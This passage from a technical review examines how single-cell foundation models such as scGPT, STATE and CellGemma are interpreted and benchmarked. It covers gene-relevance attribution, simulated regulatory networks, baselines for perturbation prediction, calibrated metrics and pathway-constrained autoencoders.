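Rⱼ = Σₖ (xⱼwⱼₖ / zₖ) Rₖ.

Each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. Suppose that an output of 6 comes from two hidden units, which contribute 4 and 2. Gene A supplies three-quarters of the first unit's input, and gene B supplies the other quarter and all of the second unit's input. Gene A then receives a relevance of 3, and gene B receives 1 + 2 = 3, so the total is still 6. A gene that lowers the output receives negative relevance. Transformers need extra rules for attention and for the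 steps that rescale vectors, and different rules can give somewhat different relevance scores.

In *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues at Microsoft Research and the Technical University of Berlin applied LRP to scGPT and to Cell2Sentence, a family of language models that read a cell as a list of gene names ordered by activity. They first compared LRP with other ways of ranking genes. They removed genes from the input one ranking at a time, starting with either the most or the least relevant, and tracked the model's score for its predicted cell type. A good ranking should produce a large gap between the two curves. The table shows this gap, using the better of two LRP variants for each model.

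| Ranking method | Cell2Sentence (410 million parameters) | Cell2Sentence (2 billion) | scGPT, blood version |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 1.283 | 1.085 | 5.140 |
| Attention combined across layers | 0.017 | −0.002 | 0.885 |
| Random order | 0.013 | 0.005 | −0.008 |

For the Cell2Sentence models, ranking genes by attention was about as useful as ordering them at random. This is more direct evidence against reading attention as an explanation than a mismatch with TRRUST, because this test compares the ranking only with the model's own behaviour, while TRRUST is a database of gene regulation that may be incomplete.

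Attribution can measure a gene's influence on an embedding or on a prediction made from it. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues cite *Scoring gene importance by interpreting single-cell foundation models* (Gold and colleagues, *Nature Biotechnology*, May 2026) among studies that estimate how much individual genes influence a model's representation of a cell. A gene's influence on the embedding can differ from its influence on a prediction, because removing the gene may move the embedding a long way in a direction that doesn't affect the cell type a probe predicts.

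### Marker genes and their context

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues trained linear probes to recognise 22 blood cell subtypes and seven broad brain cell types, with about 61,000 cells in each data set. They then traced each probe's predictions back to the genes and checked whether established marker genes, which biologists use to recognise a cell type, ranked near the top.

Relevance recovered the markers far better than gene expression levels did. For blood subtypes, it also matched the markers more closely when the probe's prediction was correct than when it was wrong. This is good evidence that the probes rely on sensible genes.

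Expression level is an easy baseline to beat, though, because the most active genes in a cell are often genes that nearly every cell needs. The team also chose the markers from expression patterns in the same blood and brain data, so the markers would be useful to any accurate classifier. As with any probe, a linear classifier trained on the raw counts would be a better comparison.

The position of a gene in the list is another complication. Cell2Sentence lists the most active genes first, and relevance was concentrated at the start of the list. The models may have learned that these genes are informative, or they may generally rely on the start of a text. The study does not separate the two explanations, but an experiment that reordered the genes could help distinguish them.

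The team also asked how models use markers that two similar subtypes share. They divided each prediction into contributions from sets of genes,

f = Σ μ_L,

where L is a set of genes and μ_L is the part of the output that involves exactly those genes. For two shared markers, they compared the contributions that involve only the markers with the contributions that involve at least one marker, alone or together with other genes. The contributions from the markers alone stayed near zero in all four pairs of subtypes tested. Those that included other genes were much larger and often favoured one subtype.

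Rezaei Jafari and colleagues conclude that shared markers become informative mainly through their context. This makes biological sense, since a gene that is equally active in two subtypes cannot distinguish them on its own. But one of their examples is a reason for caution. They treat the genes CCL5 and GZMA as shared by two kinds of memory T cell, but these genes appeared much more often in the inputs for CD8 cells than in those for the other kind. Their presence is therefore some evidence for the CD8 subtype even without context, yet their separate contribution was close to zero.

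The method may partly cause this result. A transformer mixes information from many genes in every layer, so few paths through the network involve only two chosen genes. Repeating the calculation for random pairs of genes would show whether the dependence on context is specific to shared markers.

### A network with known answers

For gene regulation, real data provide no complete answer key, since databases such as TRRUST omit many links. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues therefore simulated cells with 128 genes and a regulatory network that they had specified. Each gene had ten regulators, chosen at random, and each link had a random strength and sign (activating or repressing). Gene activity x changed over time according to

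dx = (Ax + b + γ)dt + noise,

where A contains the links, b sets the baseline activity, and γ is zero except for the gene under perturbation. The direct effects of a perturbation are Aγ. Once the system settles, the average total effect is −A⁻¹γ, which also includes effects that travel through other genes.

For example, suppose gene 1 activates gene 2 and gene 2 activates gene 3, each with a strength of 0.5, and every gene's activity decays at a rate of 1. A perturbation that raises gene 1's activity by one unit eventually raises gene 2's by 0.5 and gene 3's by 0.25. Gene 3 changes even though it has no direct link to gene 1, so a list of the genes that change will include both direct and indirect targets.

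The team trained scGPT from scratch on 8 million unperturbed cells, then connected it to STATE, a model that predicts how a population of cells responds to a perturbation, and trained the two together on unperturbed and perturbed cells. The combined model's predictions were nearly always closer to the correct perturbation than to the others. They also captured much of the pattern among the 20 most affected genes (correlation 0.704). Over all genes, however, the model's error was larger than that of a baseline that always predicts the average perturbed cell (0.855 against 0.606).

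They used LRP in two ways. In the first, they traced each predicted gene level back to the model's input for the perturbation. The resulting scores matched the true network about as well as the model's predicted changes did. Deleting the perturbation input and recording what changed gave nearly the same result. LRP was therefore faithful to the model here, but it revealed little about the network beyond the model's predictions.

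The other analysis traced each predicted expression level back through scGPT to the perturbed gene's activity in an unperturbed cell. This comes closer to testing whether the model has learned that one gene controls another. The scores identified direct links modestly better than chance (p = 0.001), and none of 999 randomly rewired networks matched them as well as the true network. But the scores did not recover the total effects of perturbations or whether links were activating or repressing.

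The actual differences between perturbed and unperturbed cells matched the network much more closely than anything derived from the model did. So the information was in the training data, but the model did not preserve or use much of it.

One likely reason is that the model did not need to learn the network. It received the identity of the perturbed gene as a separate input, and the test used new cells but the same 128 perturbations as the training data. It could have learned 128 separate responses without learning how any gene acts on another. That strategy would fail on unseen perturbations, although the model would then need another way to represent the new genes.

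LRP was more useful for judging the predictions. The larger the share of relevance that came from the perturbation input, the better the prediction tended to be (rank correlation 0.897). After the team accounted for the size and spread of the predicted changes, the correlation was still 0.666. Researchers might be able to use a low share as a sign that a prediction is unreliable, even without knowing the network.

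### Why rewired networks are a stricter control

In practice, researchers know only a few regulatory links. To imitate this, the team took the six genes that changed most after each perturbation and revealed only which of them were direct targets. They measured how many of these known targets appeared among each method's 20 highest-scoring genes. All the methods did better than chance when the baseline was random targets or swapped perturbations, but none did significantly better on the true network than on rewired networks that kept each gene's number of incoming and outgoing links.

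One can rewire a network this way by replacing two links, A→X and B→Y, with A→Y and B→X. Each regulator still has the same number of targets, and each target the same number of regulators, but the pairings are wrong. Repeating this many times removes the information about which regulator controls which target and keeps everything that depends only on how many links each gene has.

Suppose that 20 regulators control 100 genes. Ten of the genes are "hubs" with ten regulators each, and the other 90 have one regulator each. A method that lists the ten hubs first for every regulator will find an average of five true targets in its top ten, because each regulator controls half of the hubs on average. Ten genes picked at random would include only about one true target, so by that comparison the method seems to have learned a lot about regulation. But it also finds an average of five in the rewired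 networks, which shows that it has learned nothing about which regulator controls which gene.

Hubs of this kind cannot explain the result in the simulation, where every gene has ten regulators. The problem there comes from choosing the six most changed genes. A method that places all six in its top 20 will find every known target, whichever of the six are direct. Random targets usually lie outside that group of six, so any method that detects large changes will beat them. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues conclude that the methods had found the genes that changed but could not tell which of them the perturbed gene controlled directly.

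Tests on rewired networks also weaken the case for attention in real cells. Kendiukhov reports that Geneformer's attention in K562 cells has an AUROC of 0.66 on the known network and 0.63 on rewired versions of it. Most of the apparent recovery may therefore come from the number of known links per gene. That number partly reflects which genes biologists have chosen to study, because well-studied genes have more database entries.

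### What the simulation leaves out

A simulation can show that an attribution method has missed a link, reported a false one or given a real one the wrong sign. With real cells, an apparent error could come from the method, the database or the experiment. The simulation also let the team rewire half of the links into each gene, and the results still held.

But the simulated network is linear and much simpler than a cell's. Doubling a perturbation doubles its effect on the underlying state, regardless of what the cell was doing beforehand. A real gene may respond only above a threshold, stop responding once its regulator is abundant, or need two transcription factors at once. An attribution method has to assign such a gene different influence in different cells, and the simulation cannot show whether it would do so correctly.

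The links are also spread unusually evenly, since any of the 128 genes can regulate any other. In a real cell, a limited set of transcription factors controls thousands of genes. The simulation also records the activity of every regulator, which RNA counts from real cells often miss.

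## Whether embeddings predict the effects of interventions on cells

A mechanism determines what an intervention does, so the most direct way to test whether an embedding represents mechanisms is to silence a gene or add a drug, measure how real cells change, and check whether a model predicted the change. This test doesn't require a complete database of regulatory links or a simulated network. A model that has learned only co-expression will often predict the wrong change, as in the earlier example of genes B and C.

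A model's correct predictions are harder to interpret than its incorrect ones. It may correctly predict the effect of silencing a gene because its training data include experiments on similar genes, even if it does not represent how the gene acts.

### Thousands of interventions in one experiment

Most of the data on silenced and activated genes come from a method called Perturb-seq. Experimenters add a mixture of CRISPR guides to a large pool of cells, usually at a concentration low enough that most cells take up only one. Each guide leads a CRISPR protein to a particular gene, which the protein cuts, silences or activates. They then sequence the RNA in each cell and identify the guide that the cell received. To measure the effect of a perturbation, they average gene expression across the cells that received the same guide and compare it with expression in control cells, whose guides target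 no gene.

One experiment can test more than a thousand genes. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* (Roohani, Huang and Leskovec, 2024) used one screen with 1,092 perturbations in K562 leukaemia cells and another with 1,543 in RPE1 eye cells. Each screen measured more than 170,000 cells, or somewhat over 100 per perturbation. But 20,000 genes form about 200 million pairs, and a perturbation's effects can differ between cell types, so laboratories can run only a tiny share of the possible experiments.

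### Two simple baselines

The simplest baseline for predicting how cells will respond to activating an untested gene is their average response to activating the tested genes. For example, gene X might have an activity of 5.0 in control cells, on a logarithmic scale. If activating genes A, B and D raises it to 6.0, 6.5 and 5.5 respectively, the baseline predicts that activating gene E, or any other untested gene, will raise it to the average, 6.0.

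For a pair of genes, the additive baseline adds up the effects of the two single perturbations:

ŷ_AB = y_A + y_B − y₀,

where y₀ is the activity in control cells. Activating A and B together should therefore raise X to 6.0 + 6.5 − 5.0 = 7.5. If X reaches only 7.0, the combined effect is smaller than expected, which geneticists call buffering. If it reaches 8.5, the two genes act synergistically. The additive baseline can never predict either kind of interaction.

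### Seven deep-learning models against the baselines

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five foundation models (scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE) and two other deep-learning models, GEARS and CPA. Their data on pairs came from an experiment that activated 100 single genes and 124 pairs in K562 cells. They fine-tuned the models on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the other 62 pairs. They repeated this with five random splits and measured the error,

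error = √Σ(ŷ_g − y_g)²,

over the 1,000 most active genes g. Every model had a substantially larger error than the additive baseline, which does not use the data on pairs at all.

A good model should beat the additive baseline, because some gene pairs interact. Across all 124 pairs and 1,000 measured genes, the team found 5,035 effects that differed from the additive prediction by more than noise was likely to explain. But none of the models identified these interactions better than a baseline that always predicts no change from the control cells. The no-change baseline has some success because it differs greatly from the additive prediction wherever the single genes have strong effects, and buffering is fairly common there. The models also predicted mostly buffering. They rarely predicted synergy, and correct predictions of it were even rarer. Three of the models (scBERT, scGPT and UCE)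 predicted the same activity for most measured genes, whichever genes the experimenters had activated.

To test predictions for genes absent from the training experiments, the team used three data sets of silenced genes and added a small linear model:

Y ≈ GWPᵀ + b.

Y holds the activity of each measured gene after each perturbation, and b is the average response. G holds a short list of numbers for each measured gene, P holds one for each perturbed gene, and W holds the weights that connect G and P. None of the deep-learning models tested consistently beat either the linear model or the average response.

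Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also used the linear model to test the embeddings separately from the rest of each network. With gene embeddings from scGPT or scFoundation as G, the linear model outperformed the average response and did at least as well as scGPT and GEARS did with their own decoders. But it did not consistently outperform a linear model that took both G and P from a principal component analysis of the training data. The embeddings therefore contain useful information, though perhaps no more than that analysis can extract from the training data.

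Only the version that took P from perturbation experiments on another cell line consistently beat all the others. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues conclude that pretraining on collections of unperturbed cells gives only a small benefit over random embeddings, while pretraining on perturbation data improves predictions. Identifiability theory would suggest the same, since data from unperturbed cells do not determine the direction of causation.

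The comparison is limited because three of the four data sets come from K562 cells. Geneformer, UCE and scBERT were also not built for this task, so the team had to add a linear decoder to each. The team tried to be generous to the models, for example by giving UCE and scBERT the true activity of the perturbed genes after the perturbation and by asking the developers of all the models to review the team's code.

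Earlier papers reported better results partly because they used weaker baselines. For unseen genes, Roohani and colleagues compared GEARS with CPA, a prediction of no change, and a method that passes effects along an inferred regulatory network, but not with the average response. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues add that the linear model in scGPT's original evaluation seems to have predicted no change for every unseen perturbation.

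Other researchers have found that simple methods do well. In *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (2025), Wong, Hill and Moccia of Pfizer report that a simple baseline beat the leading deep-learning models. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* (2026) reports a similar result on four data sets for a related task, predicting how a known treatment affects a new group of cells.

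### Shifts that many perturbations share

The average response is a better guess when perturbing different genes has similar effects. In *Systema*, Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues (2025) showed that perturbed cells often differ from control cells in the same way, whichever gene the experimenters perturbed. In the RPE1 data, 46% of perturbed cells were in the phase before DNA copying, compared with 25% of control cells. Silencing any one of many genes damages the chromosomes, and RPE1 cells tend to react by pausing division. Responses can also be alike because the experimenters chose genes with related functions. One popular data set targets genes that maintain the endoplasmic reticulum, where cells fold many of their proteins.

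The usual score, called Pearson delta, rewards a model for predicting this shared shift. It is the correlation across genes between the predicted and measured changes from control cells:

Pearson delta = corr(ŷ − y₀, y − y₀).

The six-gene example in the table shows how this can go wrong. Genes 1 to 4 respond the same way to every perturbation, and only genes 5 and 6 have a response specific to this one.

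| Change from control | Gene 1 | Gene 2 | Gene 3 | Gene 4 | Gene 5 | Gene 6 | Pearson delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 | 1 | −1 | |
| Average response | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0.94 |
| Model with the specific effect backwards | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 0.78 |

The average response scores 0.94 without any information about this perturbation, and a model that reverses the specific effect still scores 0.78. If changes are measured from the average perturbed cell instead, the changes in the first four genes become zero and the model that reverses the effect scores −1.

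Viñas Torné and colleagues compared CPA, GEARS and scGPT with the average response on ten data sets. For unseen single genes, the average response had the best Pearson delta on all ten. To measure the shared shift in each data set, they calculated the cosine similarity between the individual responses and the average. The similarity was 0.76 for the endoplasmic reticulum data and 0.32 for one of the K562 screens. Across the ten data sets, it correlated strongly with the models' scores (0.91 for scGPT and 0.95 for GEARS). The models therefore scored well mainly on data sets where perturbations had similar effects.

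When the team measured changes from the average perturbed cell, all the scores for unseen single genes were low, though scGPT's were slightly higher than the others'. They also checked how often a prediction was closer to the measured response for the correct perturbation than to those for other perturbations. On this measure, the models were on average barely better than simply predicting the average response.

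In the large K562 screen, however, scGPT was especially accurate for genes involved in core processes such as making proteins and copying DNA. Its predictions also helped separate unseen perturbations that cause high chromosomal instability from those that cause little, with an AUROC of 0.73, while the other methods did little better than chance. So scGPT had learned something about these groups of genes that the average response does not contain. But ribosomal genes, for example, are strongly co-expressed and have similar effects when silenced, so a model could do well on them by grouping them together.

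Biologically plausible predictions aren't good evidence either. In *A recap of virtual cell releases circa June 2025*, the blogger ekernf01 warns that the average response contains relevant biological findings, which could mislead someone who didn't know they came from a baseline.

### The case for calibrated metrics

Shared shifts can't fully explain why the average response does well as a prediction. It also does well on squared error, which does not use control cells, and the models' squared errors did not vary with the size of the shared shift. Another cause, which a group at the company Shift Bioscience identified, is that most perturbations change only a few genes. A prediction can therefore be right about nearly every gene and still miss the whole effect. *Needles in the Haystack*, a 2026 conference paper, makes the same argument.

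For example, suppose a perturbation changes 10 of 1,000 genes by one unit each. A prediction that misses all 10 changes but is exactly right about the other 990 genes has an average squared error of 10/1,000 = 0.01. Now suppose someone repeats the experiment with few cells and uses the result as the prediction. The repeat captures all 10 changes, but random errors of about 0.15 in every gene give it a worse average squared error, 0.15² = 0.0225. Averaged over only the 10 affected genes, the squared errors are 1 for the first prediction and 0.0225 for the repeat.

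Mejia, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity by Design*, found this reversal in real data. They split the cells that received each perturbation in half and used one half to predict the other, which should be about as accurate as any model could be. On ordinary squared error, this "technical duplicate" came last in a large CRISPRi screen, behind both the average response and the control cells. They therefore proposed a weighted error,

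WMSE = Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²,

where the weight wᵢ is largest for genes that respond differently to this perturbation than to the others. With these weights, the duplicate came first and the control cells came last.

The error measure used in training also affects what a model learns. When Mejia and colleagues trained GEARS on ordinary squared error, its median score for pairs of genes was −0.068, on a scale where a perfect prediction scores 1 and the average response scores zero or less. Training on the weighted error raised this to 0.555, close to the duplicate. It also improved predictions for unseen genes, but these beat the average response only when the team restricted the test to the 5% of perturbations that changed the most genes.

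In October 2025, Miller and colleagues released a larger study, *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, which examined 13 metrics on 14 data sets. They call a metric well calibrated if it clearly separates uninformative predictions from ones that should be nearly as good as possible. Squared error and Pearson delta often failed this test, while weighted and rank-based metrics passed consistently. On the metrics that passed, deep-learning models beat the average response, the control cells and linear models, and sometimes the additive baseline. *Nature Biotechnology* published the work in October 2026 under a title with the milder claim that the models "can" outperform baselines.

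Miller and most of the earlier paper's co-authors worked at Shift Bioscience, which has a commercial interest in the result. The company announced the preprint as support for using virtual-cell models to find drug targets. Bo Wang, another co-author of the earlier paper, helped develop scGPT. But the failure of the technical duplicate is a strong argument regardless of who makes it, and other researchers can check it with the public data and code.

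The weighted error also has a weakness: it gives so little weight to unaffected genes that a model can predict large changes in hundreds of them with little effect on its score. In their November 2025 slides, *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*, Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze make the related objection that scoring only the most affected genes leaves out all the negative examples. They also list drawbacks of measuring changes from the average perturbed cell, such as uncertainty about what makes a good baseline.

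### What both sides' results support

Both sides agree that a high Pearson delta means little by itself, and both find that models can predict some effects specific to a perturbation. The models succeed most clearly with strong effects and with groups of genes that have related functions. The effects of perturbing unseen genes are still much harder to predict than those of perturbing new pairs of familiar genes.

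The two groups' results for pairs of genes differ less than their papers' titles suggest. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found that the additive baseline was also more accurate than the deep-learning models when they scored only the most affected genes. Miller and colleagues report that deep-learning models outperform that baseline only in some cases. The groups disagree more about whether the models outperform linear methods for single genes, and the answer depends on the metric.

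Neither side shows that the models succeed because of embeddings learned from unperturbed cells. GEARS, which improved so much with the weighted error, relies on a graph of co-expressed genes and a database of gene functions, and its developers did not pretrain it on a large collection of cells. Repeating Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues' comparison of embeddings within a single linear model, but with the weighted metrics, would help settle the dispute.

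The best metric also depends on the purpose. A company choosing 50 genes to test needs a model that ranks the strongest effects correctly, while someone simulating a whole cell also needs the model to avoid predicting changes that don't occur. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a 2026 review, recommends choosing metrics for the intended application and concludes that it is still unclear whether foundation models beat simple baselines.

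### STATE and its reliance on similar experiments

STATE, a newer model from the Arc Institute published in *Cell* in 2026, has two main parts. An encoder turns each control cell into an embedding. A decoder then combines the embeddings of a group of cells with a vector representing the perturbation and predicts the cells' gene activity afterwards.

*A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, November 2026) examined this decoder with three encoders: STATE's own, scGPT, and Tahoe-x1, which was trained on perturbation data. The perturbations were silenced genes in four cell lines. For each line, the team trained the decoder on all the data from the other three lines and some of that line's perturbations, then tested it on the rest.

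The table compares each full decoder with a linear regression. The regression's inputs are the average embedding of the control cells and the decoder's own vectors for the perturbation and the batch. The scores are Pearson deltas, averaged over the four cell lines. The two right-hand columns cover only perturbations whose effects were unlike any in the training data for that cell line.

| Encoder | Decoder, all tests | Linear regression, all tests | Decoder, unusual effects | Linear regression, unusual effects |
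|---|---|---|---|---|
| STATE's own | 0.374 | 0.377 | 0.093 | 0.148 |
| Tahoe-x1 | 0.438 | 0.398 | 0.140 | 0.159 |
| scGPT | 0.337 | 0.367 | 0.071 | 0.140 |

The average response scored 0.257 on all tests and 0.073 on unusual effects. All three decoders beat it overall, but they lost most of their advantage on effects unlike those in the training data. Tahoe-x1 gave the best overall results. This fits the earlier finding that pretraining on perturbations helps, although the encoders also differ in other ways.

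Zhang and colleagues traced this pattern to the decoder's first attention layer. For each perturbation, the layer adds nearly the same vector to every control cell, in varying amounts. Its output X, with one row per cell, is close to

X ≈ σuvᵀ,

where v is the shared direction, u holds the amount for each cell and σ sets the overall size. A matrix of this form has rank one, the lowest possible for a matrix that isn't all zeros. Different perturbations use different directions, but these also lie in a small space. The team could project the layer's output onto at most 32 fixed directions, out of 328 dimensions, without losing accuracy. The same number of random directions did not work.

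They also gave the decoder one perturbation's direction while it was predicting the effect of another, using pairs with dissimilar effects that the decoder normally predicted well. With STATE's encoder, the new prediction was always closer to the measured effect of the perturbation that supplied the direction. With Tahoe-x1, this happened in 90% of pairs. The direction therefore largely determines which response the decoder produces.

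As a result, the decoder does well when a similar response is in the training data. It accurately predicts the effect of silencing RPL6 in liver cancer cells, because RPL6 encodes part of the ribosome and the training data include other ribosomal genes with similar effects. A person could make the same prediction by looking up what happened to those other genes, without knowing what a ribosome does. The decoder does poorly on SNAPC5, which is a better test of mechanistic knowledge because its effect is unlike any in the training data.

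An accurate causal model might also need few directions, because cells may have only a limited number of ways to respond, so the low rank doesn't prove that the model lacks mechanisms. Some of the unusual effects may be mostly noise, since a weak perturbation measured in few cells can look unlike all the others. But noise can't explain why the linear regression did better than the full decoder on the unusual effects with all three encoders.

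The bottleneck is in the decoder, so the cell embeddings may contain useful information that the decoder does not use. The regression would also miss some of this information because it used only the average embedding of the control cells. A finer test would check whether differences between individual cells' embeddings predict differences in how those cells respond.

Zhang and colleagues also found that researchers can use this weakness to estimate a prediction's accuracy before running an experiment, by measuring how far the predicted response is from the nearest training response. This distance had an average rank correlation of 0.81 with accuracy (ignoring the sign), and the closest tenth of predictions were about twice as accurate as the average prediction. The distance was a less reliable guide when they removed a whole family of genes from the training data.

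### CellGemma

Google DeepMind released CellGemma on 1 December 2026. Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma*. It is a language model trained on more than 564 million single-cell profiles, and they fine-tuned it on 15,905 perturbations, including drugs, altered genes and cytokines (the proteins that immune cells use as signals), across 235 cell lines. They trained it to predict how each response differs from the average. This addresses the problem of shared shifts, because the model cannot do well in training by repeating the average.

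Repeated experiments never agree perfectly, so Wang and colleagues express accuracy as a share of the achievable signal. Across 32 test settings, CellGemma recovered 49%, while predicting the average response recovered 33% and the best earlier model with broad coverage recovered 31%. The comparison was limited because only one of the eight competing models could run in all 32 settings, according to PyTorchKR's *CellGemma* (2026).

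CellGemma beat the average response in every setting, but the margin varied widely. The table gives the correlation between predicted and measured changes in six of these settings.

| Held out of training | CellGemma | Average response |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs, in the Tahoe-100M data | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Drug mechanisms, in the Tahoe-100M data | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Cell lines, in the Tahoe-100M data | 0.73 | 0.59 |
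| Silenced genes, in K562 cells | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Silenced genes, in RPE1 cells | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Both genes of an activated pair | 0.55 | 0.49 |

CellGemma's advantage over the average response is large for new drugs and small for silenced genes in RPE1 cells, where many perturbations pause cell division and the average response is a good prediction. For pairs of activated genes that both appeared in the single-gene training data, CellGemma scored 0.74 and the average response scored 0.53. The additive baseline would be a stronger comparison for these pairs, since it uses the measured effects of both genes.

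These results weaken the earlier conclusion that foundation models cannot beat the average response. They don't show how much of the improvement comes from pretraining on unperturbed cells, because CellGemma was also trained on a very large perturbation dataset. If most of the improvement comes from the perturbation data, the results support the conclusion of Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues about which data help.

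Wang and colleagues also tested new predictions in the laboratory, with researchers at the University of Pennsylvania. They wanted to improve CAR T-cell therapy, in which doctors modify a patient's T cells to attack cells that carry a chosen marker. Many solid tumours have too little of the marker for this to work. The team used CellGemma to look for ways to raise levels of the marker GPNMB in thyroid cancer cells that had little or none. Ortiz (2026), in *New Google open model speeds cancer research*, reports that the team ran more than a million simulations covering nearly 20,000 genes and 15,000 drugs.

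Some of the compounds CellGemma proposed raised GPNMB on the surface of the cancer cells and helped CAR T cells kill them. The perturbations tested were not in CellGemma's training or evaluation data, so the model had not simply recalled the results. But PyTorchKR reports that the compounds added almost nothing in TPC-1, one of the three cell lines tested.

This is good evidence that CellGemma can suggest useful experiments, and Azizi and Barral (2026) present it that way in *CellGemma*. Measuring the model's contribution would also require knowing how often compounds chosen at random, or by a biologist, raise GPNMB. The experiment does not show why the model chose these compounds, because the model could have succeeded either by representing the pathway that controls GPNMB or by matching the compounds to chemically similar drugs that had raised GPNMB in other cells.

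### Does CellGemma represent how drugs work?

On 7 December 2026, the biologist Jonathan Ouyang published *CellGemma isn’t mechanistic*, a short blog post with a few tests of whether embeddings predict the effects of interventions on cells. The tests come from one researcher and cover a small number of drugs, but they are simple enough for others to repeat.

CellGemma receives a drug's structure in a text notation called SMILES, which allows several spellings of the same molecule, such as CCO and OCC for ethanol. A model that represents the molecule itself should make the same prediction for every spelling. Ouyang tested this with panobinostat, a cancer drug whose effects CellGemma normally predicts well. Removing the drug's name did not reduce accuracy, but rewriting its structure in an equivalent form made the predicted response weaker and less specific. Writing out the double bonds weakened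 the predicted response more than deleting the part of the molecule that makes the drug work.

Ouyang concludes that CellGemma has memorised strings of text without learning chemistry. The test does show that the model depends on how a molecule is spelled, but this may be partly because the alternative spellings were unfamiliar. Databases usually store each molecule in one standard spelling, and training on several might fix the problem. Pure memorisation also doesn't easily explain the benchmark results. CellGemma clearly beat the average response in all three data sets that held out whole drug mechanisms, so it must carry over something from other drugs. It could do this without representing the mechanism, for instance by recognising chemical fragments common in toxic drugs.

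Another test compared drugs that work in the same way but have different structures. The responses CellGemma predicted for these drugs were no more alike than those it predicted for random pairs of drugs. The model's representations of drugs with the same mechanism also became less similar in later layers, and a standard measure of chemical similarity grouped the drugs by mechanism better than any layer did. If this holds for many drugs, it is strong evidence that the embedding is not organised by mechanism. But drugs with the same target don't always have the same effect on gene activity, especially at different doses, so the predicted similarities should be compared with measured ones.

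Ouyang also tried anisomycin, which stalls the ribosomes that make proteins. At intermediate doses, moving ribosomes collide with stalled ones and set off a stress response. At high doses almost all the ribosomes stall, so fewer collide and the response weakens. A model of the mechanism should reproduce this rise and fall. CellGemma instead predicted changes of less than 3% in the stress response at every dose, along with a general increase in the activity of ribosomal genes. It also did not distinguish between doses above 5 micromolar, the highest in its training data.

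This test is hard because much of the early stress response involves chemical changes to proteins, and these changes do not appear in RNA data. The identical predictions at high doses are more informative because they suggest that the model cannot extrapolate beyond the doses it was trained on.

Ouyang's final claim, that CellGemma does worse than simple baselines even where it works, has weaker support. The post cites DenAdel and colleagues' study of training-set size and Miller and colleagues' *Nature Biotechnology* paper, both of which appeared before CellGemma's release. Miller and colleagues also argue that deep-learning models can beat such baselines.

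## Models designed to have readable or causal variables

Researchers can decide what a model's variables should represent before training it, instead of searching the trained model for biological meaning. One approach ties each variable to a list of genes known to work together. Another trains the model on perturbation experiments and assumes that each perturbation changes only a few variables. Both approaches restrict the model, which can make it less accurate, and a variable may still not represent what its designers intended.

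### Wiring variables to known pathways

The usual starting point is an autoencoder. Its encoder compresses a cell's gene activity into a short list of numbers, z, and its decoder restores the gene activity from z. Normally every number can affect every gene. A masked decoder removes most of these connections, so that the number for a pathway can affect only the genes that a curated database lists for that pathway:

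x̂ = (M ⊙ W)z + b.

W holds the weight of each pathway on each gene, and b holds the genes' baseline activity. The mask M is 1 where the database lists a gene in a pathway and 0 elsewhere. The table shows M ⊙ W for three pathways and four genes.

| Gene | Cell division (z₁) | Type I interferon (z₂) | Interferon-gamma (z₃) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MKI67 | w₁ | 0 | 0 |
| ISG15 | 0 | w₂ | 0 |
| STAT1 | 0 | w₃ | w₄ |
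| CIITA | 0 | 0 | w₅ |

Training adjusts the encoder and the five weights to reduce the reconstruction error, but the zeros never change. Suppose every weight is 1 and interferon-beta, a type I interferon, raises ISG15 and STAT1 by 2 each. Setting z₂ to 2 and the other numbers in z to 0 reproduces the values of all four genes exactly, and a biologist can read z as "interferon response, no change in division".

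*Biologically informed deep learning to query gene programs in single-cell atlases* (Lotfollahi, Rybakov and colleagues, 2023) introduced a model of this kind called expiMap. Because curated lists are incomplete, expiMap can add genes to a pathway, with a penalty for each addition. Another penalty switches off pathways that contribute little. The team trained expiMap on 32,484 immune cells from healthy people, then added 13,576 cells from eight people with lupus, some of them treated with interferon-beta. As expected, the variables that differed most between treated and untreated cells were those named after interferon pathways.

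In *AUTOENCODIX*, Joas, Jurenaite and colleagues (2025) trained a masked model called Ontix on 9,267 samples of patients' tumours. Its 29 variables represent the broadest categories in the Reactome pathway database. Cancers of the central nervous system had distinctive values for the variables representing immune processes, vesicle transport and the neuronal system.

Joas and colleagues also tried a mask whose results were easy to check, in which each variable represented a chromosome. The X-chromosome variable clearly separated men from women. The Y-chromosome variable did not, which they attribute to the chromosome's small size and few genes. Training favours variables that explain a lot of the variation in the data, so a correctly labelled variable can end up carrying almost no information. The X-chromosome result is also limited evidence of a shared process, because a single gene, XIST,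 is highly active in women and nearly silent in men, and could separate the sexes by itself.

The restrictions made Ontix worse at reconstructing its input than the unmasked autoencoders. Its embeddings still did well in prediction tasks, and with some settings they beat PCA, though no design was consistently the best.

Liu, Rosenhahn and colleagues (2024), in *A variational autoencoder trained with priors from canonical pathways increases the interpretability*, of gene-expression data, used a softer constraint. They left the decoder unmasked but penalised each of 50 variables for departing from the average activity of the genes in its pathway:

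loss = reconstruction error + β × departure from the pathway averages.

Raising β from 1 to 250 increased the reconstruction error from 2,759 to 5,740. The pathway information did not cause this increase, because a model with the same β and no pathway information had an error of 5,900. A high β makes the variables easy to interpret, but only by keeping them close to averages that anyone could calculate without a neural network.

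### When the name and the meaning differ

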